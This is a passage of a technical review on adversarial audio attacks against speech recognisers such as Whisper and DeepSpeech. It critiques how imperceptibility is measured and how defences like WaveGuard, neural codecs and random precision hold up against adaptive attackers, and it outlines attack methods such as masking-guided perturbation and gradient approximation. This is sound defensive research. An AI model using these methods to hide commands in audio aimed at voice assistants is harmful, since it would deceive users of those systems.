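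Zhan and colleagues report the same interval as an SNR of 15 to 45 dB, without the minus signs. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) attributes SNRs between 30 and 40 dB to Carlini and Wagner, probably based on their two mean loudness figures, −31 and −38 dB. In the worked example, dropping the minus sign would overstate the SNR by 14 dB, a factor of 25 in power. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* also wrongly states that a smaller SNR means a smaller perturbation.

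The study of vocal masks uses another decibel measure, which divides the intensity of the altered recording, rather than that of the perturbation, by the intensity of the original. In the worked example, the altered recording is only 0.01 dB more intense than the original if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the speech. A value near zero is almost no help in judging how audible the change is.

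Even a correctly labelled decibel figure doesn't show whether people can hear a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the ambient noise of a quiet room and a person talking, but people can hear that noise whenever nobody is talking. Carlini and Wagner concede that their measure may be imperfect and assert that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible, but the measure cannot be used to determine how small it must be.

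Pauses are a particular problem because an overall SNR averages them with the loud parts. Suppose half of a recording is speech with an RMS value of 2,828 and the other half is a pause with background noise of 20. The overall value is again 2,000, so a steady perturbation of 100 has an overall SNR of 26 dB. But in the pause, the perturbation is five times as strong as the background noise, so the SNR there is −14 dB. The segmental SNR, which computes the SNR in short stretches and averages the decibel values, is 7.5 dB here. It reflects the pause better but still does not account for how hearing works.

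### Masking thresholds

Even in silence, people cannot hear a tone below a certain level, called the threshold in quiet, which depends on the tone's frequency. A louder sound, called the masker, raises the threshold at frequencies near its own. A faint tone at 1,100 Hz that is audible by itself may therefore become inaudible when a 60 dB tone plays at 1,000 Hz. A loud sound also hides quieter ones that come immediately before or after it. MP3 compression relies on a model of these effects.

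In their 2018 attack on Kaldi, Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 model to decide where to put the perturbation. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the original recording into short windows and compute the strength of each frequency in each window.
2. Add up the energy in bands that approximate the ear's frequency resolution, and compute from these a hearing threshold H(t, k) for every time t and frequency k.
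3. Measure the level D(t, k) of the current perturbation on the same decibel scale and calculate the remaining room, Φ(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k).
4. Add a tolerance λ to Φ, replace negative results with zero, and rescale everything to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply the attack's gradient by these factors and by a rescaled copy of H, then update the audio and return to step 3.

For example, if the threshold is 40 dB and the perturbation is 30 dB, Φ is 10 dB and the perturbation can grow. If the threshold is 20 dB and the perturbation is 35 dB, Φ is −15 dB. With λ = 0, the factor is zero, and the perturbation stops growing at that time and frequency. With λ = 20, adding λ to Φ gives +5 dB, so the perturbation can keep growing even though it is already above the threshold.

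The factors slow the growth of the perturbation but do not remove what is already there. Neighbouring frequencies also affect each other, so the perturbation can exceed the threshold even with λ = 0. Schönherr and colleagues therefore also report φ, the excess over the threshold averaged over all times and frequencies. (They define it from the positive values of Φ, but by their own formula these mark places below the threshold, so the sign must be the other way round.)

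The table shows results for speech after 500 steps, with the word error rate again measured against the target text. The SNRs cover only successful examples.

| Tolerance λ | Word error rate | Excess φ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 15.88 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 17.93 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 21.76 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 19.38 dB |

A stricter threshold makes the attack less reliable. The best setting also depends on how audibility is measured, since φ is lowest at λ = 0 and the SNR is highest at λ = 20. An attacker who chose λ by SNR would exceed the hearing thresholds by more than one who chose it by φ.

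Perturbations were easier to hide in music, where φ was between 2.02 and 4.92 dB after the same number of steps. However, φ never reached zero, and masking thresholds are estimates for a typical listener at an assumed volume. A listening test is needed to determine whether people notice the remaining distortion.

### The tests by Schönherr and colleagues

Schönherr and colleagues ran two tests in a soundproof chamber with headphones, which made the perturbations easier to hear than they would be in a living room.

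In the first test, 22 people typed out what they heard in 21 clips. Nine clips were originals, nine were adversarial, and three contained only the difference between an adversarial clip and its original. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the adversarial clips. Their error rate against the hidden text was far above 100%, and the few words that matched were short ones, such as "is" and "the", that also occurred in the original sentence.

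The difference clips are the most convincing evidence that people did not hear the commands. With the original speech removed, nothing masked the perturbation, yet nobody recognised any speech in it.

The 22 listeners made many errors on the originals because none of them was a native English speaker and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*. Native speakers, who would normally make fewer errors, might have revealed a small loss of clarity that these listeners' ordinary mistakes hid, although a difference of 0.02 percentage points is not evidence of one.

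The second test measured quality with MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), a standard method in which listeners compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabeled copy of the original (the hidden reference) and a deliberately poor version (the anchor). Researchers exclude listeners who too often fail to rate the hidden reference highly or who rate the anchor too highly. In this test, the anchor was an adversarial example made without masking thresholds.

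Thirty people rated nine sets of clips, three each of speech, music and birdsong. The researchers excluded three of the listeners, and the rest almost always gave the hidden reference 100 points. They rated the masked examples significantly higher than the anchor, so masking clearly helped. They normally rated the original higher still, except in one set of birdsong, where they often rated the two similarly.

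The listeners could therefore usually hear a difference when they had both versions. Schönherr and colleagues reply that the victim would not have the original for comparison. That is a good reason to think the victim would not become suspicious, but this is a weaker claim than that the change is inaudible. Their two tests together support the claims that the original words remain clear and that listeners do not hear the command, but not that the two versions sound the same.

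### The test by Qin and colleagues

Qin and colleagues used masking against Lingvo in 2019. According to Zhan and colleagues, Qin's team first found a small perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's method and then reshaped it with a model of hearing. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* points out that this second stage makes a perturbation of a given power harder to notice but does not improve the SNR an attack needs.

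For the listening study, Qin and colleagues randomly selected 100 of their 1,000 masked examples and recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In three experiments, participants judged whether a clip contained noise, which of two clips was the original, and whether two clips were identical.

When listeners compared a masked example with one made by Carlini and Wagner's method, they chose the masked one as better 83% of the time. Someone who hears no difference would choose it half the time by chance. If listeners heard the difference and preferred the masked example in a share p of the comparisons, and guessed in the rest, then

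0.83 = p + (1 − p)/2

and p is 0.66. By this estimate, listeners could hear that the unmasked example was worse in about two-thirds of the comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's description of their perturbation as "nearly inaudible".

Qin and colleagues report that the 83% was not statistically distinguishable from the result when the clean recording replaced the masked example. But listeners could choose each over a noisy alternative equally often even if they could tell the two apart side by side. The experiments that compare the masked example directly with its original are therefore better evidence of whether the change is audible.

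### Noise without an audible command

In many other studies, a large share of listeners noticed something wrong but hardly anyone understood the command. Yakura and Sakuma had 25 people listen to each of the six music clips they had tested on DeepSpeech. Depending on the clip, 32% to 56% heard something abnormal, and nobody heard the target phrase. They cite a similar result for CommanderSong, where about 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise but only 2.2% thought the lyrics had changed.

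Yakura and Sakuma then showed their listeners eight phrases and asked which one the clip contained. Across the six clips, 69% of the answers were "not sure", 27% were wrong and 4% were right. Among the people who chose a phrase, 13% were right, close to the one in eight expected from guessing. Telling people what to listen for had no measurable effect. Devil's Whisper warns that hidden commands can become easier to hear once a person knows the words, so this test is more demanding than the first question.

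The attack in *Zero-query Adversarial Attack On Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* starts from a quiet recording of the spoken command, so a similar study tested whether listeners might hear it. Listeners heard ten ordinary songs and ten examples from each of three attacks, and classified each clip as normal, noisy or containing background speech. Anyone who chose background speech had to write down the words and could then listen again.

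When the clips came from a loudspeaker, 13.16% of the answers for this attack were "normal", 71.58% "noisy" and 15.26% "background speech". Listeners recognised 3.68% of the commands. These percentages are consistent with 190 answers, which would mean that people heard speech 29 times and identified the command seven times. A trace of the spoken command was therefore sometimes audible, but most listeners missed it. The perturbation was conspicuous, since 87% of the answers reported noise or speech.

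*SirenAttack* (2019) tested whether words remained clear. Each participant listened to 20 original and 20 adversarial clips of single spoken words in a quiet place. Participants recognised the word in 93.5% of the original clips and 92% of the adversarial ones, and nobody heard the word that the attacker wanted. The adversarial clips sounded a little noisy to 38.5% of participants and noisy to another 10.5%. The study calls the attack stealthy, partly because few participants thought that the noise came from the clips themselves. The attack fails the stricter standard that listeners should hear no noise, since about half of the participants heard some.

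### What PESQ and STOI measure

Listening tests take time and money, so some researchers use a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) compares an altered recording with the original and returns a score from −0.5 to 4.5, where higher is better. Engineers developed it to test telephone networks and speech codecs. It divides both recordings into frequency bands modelled on human hearing, measures how they differ in each band over time, and converts the differences into the score.

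*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* recommends PESQ as a practical test of whether an adversarial example is inaudible. But PESQ estimates quality rather than audibility, and a telephone caller can hear a faint hiss and still rate the line as good. Abdullah and colleagues add that metrics for telephone lines effectively measure jitter, packet loss and white noise, which existing attacks don't target. PESQ was therefore not designed for the kind of distortion that adversarial perturbations introduce.

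STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how well people will understand the words in a recording. Its designers wanted to evaluate noise-reduction programs, which can make speech sound cleaner without making it easier to understand. STOI splits the original and altered recordings into frequency bands and compares how the energy in each band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. A score near 1 means the patterns match closely.

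A high STOI score is evidence that the original words are still clear, though weaker evidence than listeners' transcripts. It is little help in judging whether the perturbation is audible. STOI leaves out the stretches where the original is silent before comparing the recordings, so a hiss in the pauses, where people are most likely to notice it, hardly affects the score. Neither PESQ nor STOI measures whether people can hear a command hidden in a song.

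An attacker can also optimise adversarial audio to score well on a speech quality model. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) attacked a neural network that predicts speech quality without the original recording, and found perturbations that changed its ratings of the speech, the background and the overall quality. If a paper uses the same quality model to create and evaluate an adversarial example, a high score may only mean that the attack exploited a weakness in the model.

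Abdullah and colleagues suggest building better measures from models of hearing. One candidate is the tone-to-noise ratio, which measures how far a tone stands out from the sound around it. Researchers would first need to compare any new measure with listening tests, including tests of adversarial audio.

### Designing a listening test

A listening test needs unaltered clips as controls. If 40% of people report noise in an adversarial song, the result means little until researchers know how many report noise in the original song on the same equipment. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* includes this comparison in its test. Thirty-five listeners heard 30 pairs of clips and decided whether the clips in each pair were identical. In 21 pairs, one clip was adversarial, and in the other nine, the clips were identical. A person who hears no differences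 and always answers "identical" gets 30% right, while one who always answers "different" gets 70% right. Because the overall score is a poor measure, researchers need to compare how often people answer "different" for each kind of pair.

Another drawback of asking people directly whether a clip is noisy is that their answers depend partly on how willing they are to complain. In a forced-choice test, people hear the original and the altered clip in random order and have to say which one is altered, even if they aren't sure. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time. The share of comparisons in which people heard the difference is therefore roughly twice the share of correct answers, minus one.

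This method needs many answers. If people are right in 50 of 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Their long-run accuracy could therefore be as high as 60%, which is what they would score if they heard the difference in one comparison out of five and guessed on the rest. Small tests of hidden commands have the same limitation. If none of 25 listeners hears the command, the true share of people who would hear it could still be as high as 11%.

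To test whether listeners can hear the command, researchers should ask them to write down everything they hear before showing them a list of phrases. If the same people also transcribe unaltered speech, researchers can use the transcripts to check whether the original words remain clear. They should include the loudest successful examples as well as the best ones, because an average attack may sound worse than a selected demonstration.

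Results also depend on the listeners and their listening conditions. Abdullah and colleagues criticise existing studies for neglecting listeners' age, first language and hearing range, as well as equipment and background noise. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that researchers cannot control participants' hearing or equipment on Mechanical Turk, and that claims of imperceptibility must be tested in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones. Its own online study therefore examines only whether altered audio remains plausible to listeners.

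Tests in a soundproof chamber show whether attentive people can hear the perturbation under good conditions, so they are the right way to check a claim that nobody can hear it. To estimate how many people would notice an attack in daily life, researchers need tests in ordinary rooms with cheap loudspeakers. *Dompteur* (2021) let participants in its quality test use either headphones or loudspeakers but required them to say which, which at least made it possible to compare the two groups.

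Small details of a listening test can also reveal the answer to participants. For *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, 25 colleagues and friends of the researchers judged whether clips were clean, compared them with the originals and transcribed some of them. These tasks cover all three claims. But the survey played the clips through SoundCloud, which displays a small waveform, so a participant could have seen a perturbation in a pause without hearing it. The researchers' friends may also have known what the study was about.

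### SNR limits in recent attacks

In Chen and colleagues' 2021 table, 18 of the 33 rows for attacks other than those on microphone hardware record no listener survey. Some recent work still relies on a numerical limit. *Hearing the Unspoken*, from 2026, fixes the SNR of every attack at 20 dB and uses no human subjects. Xie and colleagues prefer SNR to the maximum norm, arguing that the ear responds to energy and not to the size of individual samples. TransferBreaker, also from 2026, requires an SNR of at least 27 dB.

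Using the same SNR makes attacks on the same recordings easier to compare, since none can succeed simply by being louder, but it does not show that people would fail to notice them. At 20 dB, the perturbation has one-hundredth of the speech's power. Schönherr and colleagues' masked examples had average SNRs of about 18 to 22 dB, and listeners still usually rated the originals higher. The perturbations in *Hearing the Unspoken* have no masking constraint, so they are probably easier to hear at the same SNR. Xie and colleagues call the 20 dB limit "realistic", but only a listening test could show how a bystander would react to three seconds of this sound.

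An SNR limit is even less useful for some other recent attacks. When an attack resynthesises speech, as in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the new waveform can differ greatly from the original and still sound similar. The limit is also a poor fit for the short segments played before speech to make Whisper transcribe nothing. Masking is too brief for the later speech to hide a 0.64-second segment, so a listener would probably hear it as a separate noise. A useful test would measure whether people find that noise suspicious.

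## Testing attacks on defended recognisers

Most of the recognisers in the experiments so far had no defence. A developer who adds one, such as compressing every recording before transcription, can test it by running known adversarial examples through the system and counting how many still work. The count is often low, but this is weak evidence of security because whoever made those examples did not know about the compression.

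### Adaptive and non-adaptive attackers

Let C be the processing that a defender places in front of the recogniser f. A non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about C and computes the perturbation on f alone. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and looks for a δ that works on the whole system. For a target text t, that means minimising

ℓ(f(C(x + δ)), t)

instead of ℓ(f(x + δ), t). Abdullah and colleagues assume that the adaptive attacker knows the defence completely, including its parameters, while *WaveGuard* also counts partial knowledge. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, use the same two types for systems that identify voices. Both surveys treat resistance to non-adaptive attackers as the minimum for a usable defence.

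Disrupting existing adversarial examples is a low bar for a defence, because the quietest perturbation that works has no margin for disturbance. Carlini and Wagner needed only about 10 dB more distortion to make their examples withstand slight noise. The next attacker may need to add no more than that to defeat a defence that only disrupts old examples.

Yang and colleagues reported good results for an early detector that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two normally agree for ordinary speech, but a hidden command tends to be garbled or lost when the rest of the recording is missing. The team tried some adaptive attacks, but according to *WaveGuard*, later researchers fooled the detector every time, with little extra perturbation, by optimising their examples for several cut-off points at once.

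A defence can still be useful if an adaptive attacker gets through, provided that it makes the attack much harder. Abdullah and colleagues measure this difficulty by the resources the attacker needs, such as extra queries, and by the audible distortion in the attack. *Dompteur* uses distortion to argue for its defence, reporting that examples from an adaptive attacker built against it were still clearly perceivable.

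### What defences assume about the perturbation

Input transformation replaces x with C(x) before recognition. The defender may filter, compress or resample the sound, or clean it with a neural network, as AudioPure does with a diffusion model. These methods depend on C preserving the speech but not the perturbation. Wong and Shen suggest a low-pass filter against the segments that silence Whisper, but it would work only while the attacker relies on the frequencies it removes. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* reports that compression with the neural codec EnCodec stopped nearly all attacks made without it in mind, but warns that an adaptive attacker might bypass it. In the same study, a noise-reduction program stopped every attack re-recorded by a microphone, but 70% of the original files still worked, so a defence tested on one delivery path may fail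 on another.

Adversarial training changes the model instead. For each training recording, the developer searches for a harmful perturbation within a limit ε and then adjusts the weights θ so that the model transcribes the altered recording correctly. In symbols, training minimises the average of

max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training assumes that future perturbations will resemble those used in training, in size and kind. Searching for these perturbations also makes training much slower. Abdullah and colleagues add that the model may become less accurate on ordinary speech, and that the method may not help against signal-processing attacks such as Kenansville, which exploit the feature extraction in front of the model.

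A detector rejects suspicious recordings without changing the recogniser, so even a perfect one cannot recover what the speaker said. Detection relies on adversarial audio differing measurably from ordinary audio. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one detector that classifies the features of the sound and another, MVP-EARS, that compares the transcripts of several recognisers. MVP-EARS depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly between recognisers, since an example that fooled them all in the same way would pass.

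Randomised smoothing adds fresh random noise to several copies of a recording, transcribes each copy and combines the results. It relies on the noise being strong enough to drown out the perturbation but weak enough for the recogniser to transcribe the speech. For an image classifier, a majority vote can guarantee mathematically that no δ below a certain Euclidean norm changes the winning label. Transcripts are harder to combine because they differ in length, so a program has to align them before taking a vote on each word. The guarantee also does not cover an attack that makes a large change to the waveform without bothering listeners.

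### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard*, from 2021, is a detector built on input transformations. It transcribes both the recording and a transformed copy, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ by more than a threshold:

CER(f(x), f(g(x))) > threshold

Here g is the transformation and CER is the character error rate. The researchers tried five transformations. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding the samples to fewer bits, and filtering. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One computes the mel spectrogram, which discards the phase, and then estimates a waveform from it. The other uses linear predictive coding (LPC), which models each short stretch of speech as noise passed through a filter that represents the vocal tract.

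Every transformation worked well against attacks that were not designed to evade the defence. Detection accuracy was 95% to 100% for three targeted attacks, including one that Qin and colleagues had hardened against room echoes. It was lower, at 83% to 92%, for a universal perturbation, because that attack only garbles the sentence instead of replacing it with a different one, so the two transcripts are more alike.

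The adaptive attack had to make both transcripts match the target. It minimised

c · ‖δ‖₂² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, t) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

with a limit on the largest change to any sample. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the researchers used a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real transformation when computing the transcript, and substitutes a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in treats g as if it left the sound unchanged.

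The table shows results for DeepSpeech on 100 Common Voice recordings. Half of the test clips were adversarial, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Without the defence, the same attack needed an average peak of 81, or −45.3 dB relative to the speech.

| Transformation | Accuracy, non-adaptive | Accuracy, adaptive | Mean peak of δ | Relative loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 50% | 342 | −32.7 dB |
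| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Mel, limit 500 | 100% | 95.5% | 500 | −29.4 dB |
| Mel, limit 4,000 | 100% | 50% | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |
| LPC, limit 500 | 100% | 86% | 500 | −29.4 dB |
| LPC, limit 4,000 | 100% | 50% | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |

Filtering detected almost every attack in the first test but was practically useless in the second, where the attacker defeated it by making the perturbation only about 1 dB louder. Defeating the mel and LPC versions took a perturbation more than 25 times as large as on the undefended model. *WaveGuard* concludes that these two are robust because the perturbations that defeat them are audible. It judges audibility by relative loudness, which is a poor substitute for human listeners, but at −15 dB the conclusion is probably right.

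The figure of 2,461 comes from one search, and a better search might find a lower one. The simplest stand-in gradient did not work at all for the mel and LPC versions, so the researchers had to write a more accurate one. If they had stopped there, both defences would have looked stronger than they were.

False alarms also limit such a detector in practice. If one command in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary commands, users will see about 100 false alarms for every attack. *WaveGuard* makes the same point without the numbers and recommends the mel version because it caught the most attacks when the researchers allowed almost no false alarms.

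### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound to a short code and reconstructs it. The codecs in recent studies use residual vector quantisation. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a first codebook replaces each vector with its nearest entry. Each later codebook does the same with the remaining error. To illustrate with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the first codebook contains multiples of ten and the second contains whole numbers. The value 13.4 becomes 10 + 3, and the codec discards the 0.4. A perturbation that shifts the value to 13.45 doesn't change the result, but one that shifts it to 13.6 changes the result to 14. Adding codebooks preserves more of the speech but also more of the perturbation.

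Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, asked what number of codebooks best protects a recogniser. They placed three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, and ran three untargeted attacks. One was ordinary PGD on the recogniser alone. The other two were adaptive and differed only in how they estimated the gradient through the codebooks.

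An intermediate number of codebooks often gave the lowest error rate under the non-adaptive attack. With too few, the codec damaged the speech, and with too many, it let the perturbation through. The table gives Whisper's word error rates, including those for two older compression formats. The perturbation limits are the largest change allowed to any sample, in recordings scaled to a peak of 1.

| Processing | Non-adaptive PGD, limit 0.001 | Adaptive, simplest gradient, limit 0.005 |
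|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | not applicable |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% |

In the last three rows, the adaptive attacker knew about the codec and could change each sample five times as much as the non-adaptive attacker, yet did less damage. Every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so a competent adaptive attacker could have reused the non-adaptive examples and done at least as well. The adaptive test used only half of the 1,000 recordings, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. The low error rates are therefore evidence that the attack failed to optimise, not that the codecs are safe.

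Prescott and colleagues reached the same diagnosis by tracking the loss during the attack, which barely changed. The simplest gradient is computed as if the codec returned its input unchanged, so it ignores the jumps between codebook entries. Their third attack replaces each choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries, which has a usable gradient. It then gradually concentrates the weight on the nearest entry. The final test still uses the real codec.

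This attack caused far more errors with a small or medium number of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of the setting that had done best in the non-adaptive test. In most combinations of codec and recogniser, though not DAC with Whisper, the error rate now fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew. A developer who relied on the first test would therefore have chosen a codec setting for the wrong reason. Prescott and colleagues do not claim to have found the worst case, since they used one fixed schedule for the weights with every codec. Their results also cover only untargeted attacks.

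### Varying the numerical precision

Modern hardware can run the same network at different numerical precisions. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits and divide them differently between range and accuracy. The rounding errors are tiny and ordinary transcripts hardly change, but Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* that adversarial examples are less stable. They propose choosing the precision at random for each recording, which requires no retraining.

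Targeted attacks on 100 LibriSpeech recordings were used to test a defence that runs the recogniser at a randomly chosen numerical precision. When the attacker computed the adversarial examples on a version of Whisper at FP32, all of them produced the exact target at FP32, 28% did at FP16 and 39% did at BF16. When the precision was chosen at random from these three, 56% did. Across the 12 models and two attacks in the English test, the success rate under random precision ranged from 34% to 88%.

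These rates are lower than 100%, but they may be enough for an attacker who can play the sound more than once. A third of the time, the defence picks the precision for which the attacker prepared the sound. If the attack always works at that precision, an attacker who plays the sound three times has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers also compared the output only with the attacker's target, so the recogniser may have transcribed the original words incorrectly even when the attack failed.

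Clean accuracy stayed about the same for most of the models when the numerical format changed. Whisper's word error rate, for example, was between 2.03% and 2.05% at every precision. But the word error rate of one recurrent model, which its developers had trained at FP16, rose from 2.9% to 5.8% when it ran at BF16, and the share of sentences with at least one error rose from 32% to 59%. Pizarro and colleagues' statement that changing the format does not degrade baseline performance therefore does not hold for all of the models.

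The same idea also gives a detector, which transcribes a recording at all three precisions and measures how much the transcripts differ. Pizarro and colleagues measure its quality by the probability that an adversarial recording scores higher than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector reached 0.91 to 0.98 on the CTC and recurrent models but only 0.75 to 0.86 on the Transformer and Whisper models. An earlier detector, DistriBlock, did better on ten of the 12 models, but it needs the recogniser's probabilities and not just its text.

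For the adaptive test, the attacker minimised the average loss over all three precisions. Every attack succeeded, and the detector's score fell to 0.47 or 0.48. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio was only 1 to 2.4 dB lower than for the non-adaptive examples, so evading the defence required only slightly more noise. Combining the defence with DistriBlock was more effective. The strongest combination lowered the ratio to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, where the perturbation is roughly as powerful as the speech, but the attack still escaped detection.

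People would easily notice so much noise, as Pizarro and colleagues argue, but, as with CommanderSong, they may not suspect that it hides a command. The adaptive tests also covered only CTC models on German speech, so it is still unknown how much noise an attacker would need against a protected Whisper.

### An attack through resynthesised speech

The defences above mostly look for a small signal added to a waveform. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, instead alters a representation of the recording and uses a vocoder to rebuild the whole recording from it. The attack optimises for errors on undefended Whisper small, and penalises features that change abruptly from frame to frame and unusual energy at high frequencies.

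The researchers compared it with established attacks on Whisper small, using 999 LibriSpeech recordings. Four versions of the model had undergone different kinds of adversarial training, and the table gives the range of their word error rates.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
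| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% | 39.2% | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| PGD with momentum and smoothing | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

Without a defence, Muting Whisper was the strongest attack in the table and the feature attack was among the weaker. Adversarial training reversed this. A developer who tested the trained models only with Muting Whisper would have found error rates of about 6%, practically the same as without an attack, and might have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

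But the 6% is a non-adaptive result. The researchers prepared every attack on the undefended model and then played the same audio to the defended ones. The silencing segment exploited weights that training had since changed, and the experiment did not test whether an attacker could learn a new segment on the trained model. An attacker with access to the defended model might also push the feature attack's result above 70%.

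The result leaves open whether adversarial training can stop the feature attack. Such training protects mainly against the kinds of perturbation it includes, and the training data contained no resynthesised speech. A developer could add such examples, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* calls for defences that take the feature space into account.

WaveGuard's designers meant it to flag adversarial recordings, but the table reports how well its transformation cleans them. A transcript with an error rate of 57% after the transformation might differ enough from the original transcript to trigger an alarm, but we can't tell from the error rate how often that would happen. The study also includes a voting defence called "PVP Vote", under which almost every attack stayed close to its full strength and Muting Whisper still reached 79.5%. The study does not cite Pizarro and colleagues, so PVP Vote may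 or may not be their method. If it is, random precision protects much less against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones.

The same audio also caused errors on other models:

| Target | Defence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | adversarial training, one version | 64.9% |
| Whisper tiny | WaveGuard | 54.8% |
| Whisper large | none | 53.0% |
| HuBERT with CTC | none | 39.8% |
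| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | none | 42.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | low-pass filter | 48.2% |

On HuBERT, the error rate stayed above 30% under every defence. On wav2vec 2.0, the low-pass filter increased the error rate. The feature attack's error rate on unseen models was on average 26.6 percentage points higher than the best competing attack's. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the representation, which encodes phonetic information that many recognisers use. That is plausible, but resynthesis alone could also disturb some models more than others. The control without the attack objective had an error rate of 6.6%, but this figure appears to be for Whisper small, and the study gives no such figure for the CTC models.

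### Whether listeners still hear the original words

A limit on ‖δ‖ usually serves as a rough guarantee that the words have not changed. If no sample of a speech recording moves by more than a thousandth of the peak, "open" cannot have become "close". This argument fails once a vocoder has rebuilt the sound. The attack limits how far the representation may move, but nobody knows in advance how a change of a given size will sound. A large enough change could turn one phoneme into another, and a recogniser that transcribed the new phoneme would be right. The 70% would then measure how well the attacker altered the speech, and the recordings would not be adversarial examples.

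The claim therefore rests on a listening test, in which ten volunteers transcribed adversarial recordings with a word error rate of 5.47%. There is no matching figure for the original recordings, but this hardly matters, because the attack can have added at most 5.47 percentage points to the listeners' error rate, far below Whisper small's error rate of 75%.

The volunteers also judged two sets of 100 samples. They heard no difference between the original and adversarial versions in 86% of the pairs, and no noticeable distortion in 92% of the adversarial clips played alone. These answers are weaker evidence, partly because the study mentions no control pairs of identical clips. A volunteer who rarely reports differences would have produced a similar result. The answers also support the claim that the speech sounds natural, which matters less here than whether the words are the same.

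Three programs that predict speech quality without a reference recording scored the adversarial audio at 2.95, 3.53 and 3.59, and the originals at 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76. A vocoder can produce a clean recording of the wrong word, so good scores do not show that the words were preserved. Liao and colleagues also used these programs to compare attacks fairly. Since no common norm exists for added noise, added segments and rebuilt speech, they discarded any setting with a predicted quality below 2.5 and kept the most damaging one that remained. The feature attack scored higher than all the waveform attacks in the table on all three programs, so its advantage did not come from lower predicted quality. For PGD, however, they chose the loudest setting they had tried, and its predicted quality was still well above the limit. A louder setting might also have passed and narrowed the gap.

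The evidence that English listeners understood the original words is good for a study of this size. More listeners, transcripts of the unaltered recordings, and confirmation that nobody had heard the clean version before transcribing the altered one would strengthen it. The study reports no listener transcripts for the Chinese recordings, where the attack caused character error rates of about 66% under adversarial training.

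### What a robustness claim has to report

Calling a defence "robust" is meaningless without stating the attack budget. For example, WaveGuard's mel version is robust when the attacker may change each sample by up to 500, but useless when the limit is 4,000. When a norm does not apply, evaluators have to use listeners' transcripts instead.

A claim also has to include what the attacker knew about the defence and how the attack used that knowledge. Calling the attack "adaptive" is not enough, as the codec study shows. As a simple check, the adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the non-adaptive one at the same budget. If it does less, the search has failed and the test has to be repeated with a better search.

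Evaluations should report accuracy on clean speech alongside accuracy under attack, because a defence that rejected every recording would stop every attack but transcribe nothing. For a detector, they should report the false-alarm rate on clean speech.

Finally, the test needs several types of attack. Lan and colleagues rank defences by generality, placing highest those that do not depend on any particular attack. They note that such defences can resist any attack "theoretically", which is a reason to test them on more attacks. The table shows what four of the studies cover.

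| Study | Attack budget | Attacker's knowledge of the defence | Clean speech | Goals tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WaveGuard* | limit on each sample | none, full | false alarms | targeted and untargeted; adaptive only targeted |
| Prescott and colleagues | limit on each sample | none, full with two gradients | error rate | untargeted |
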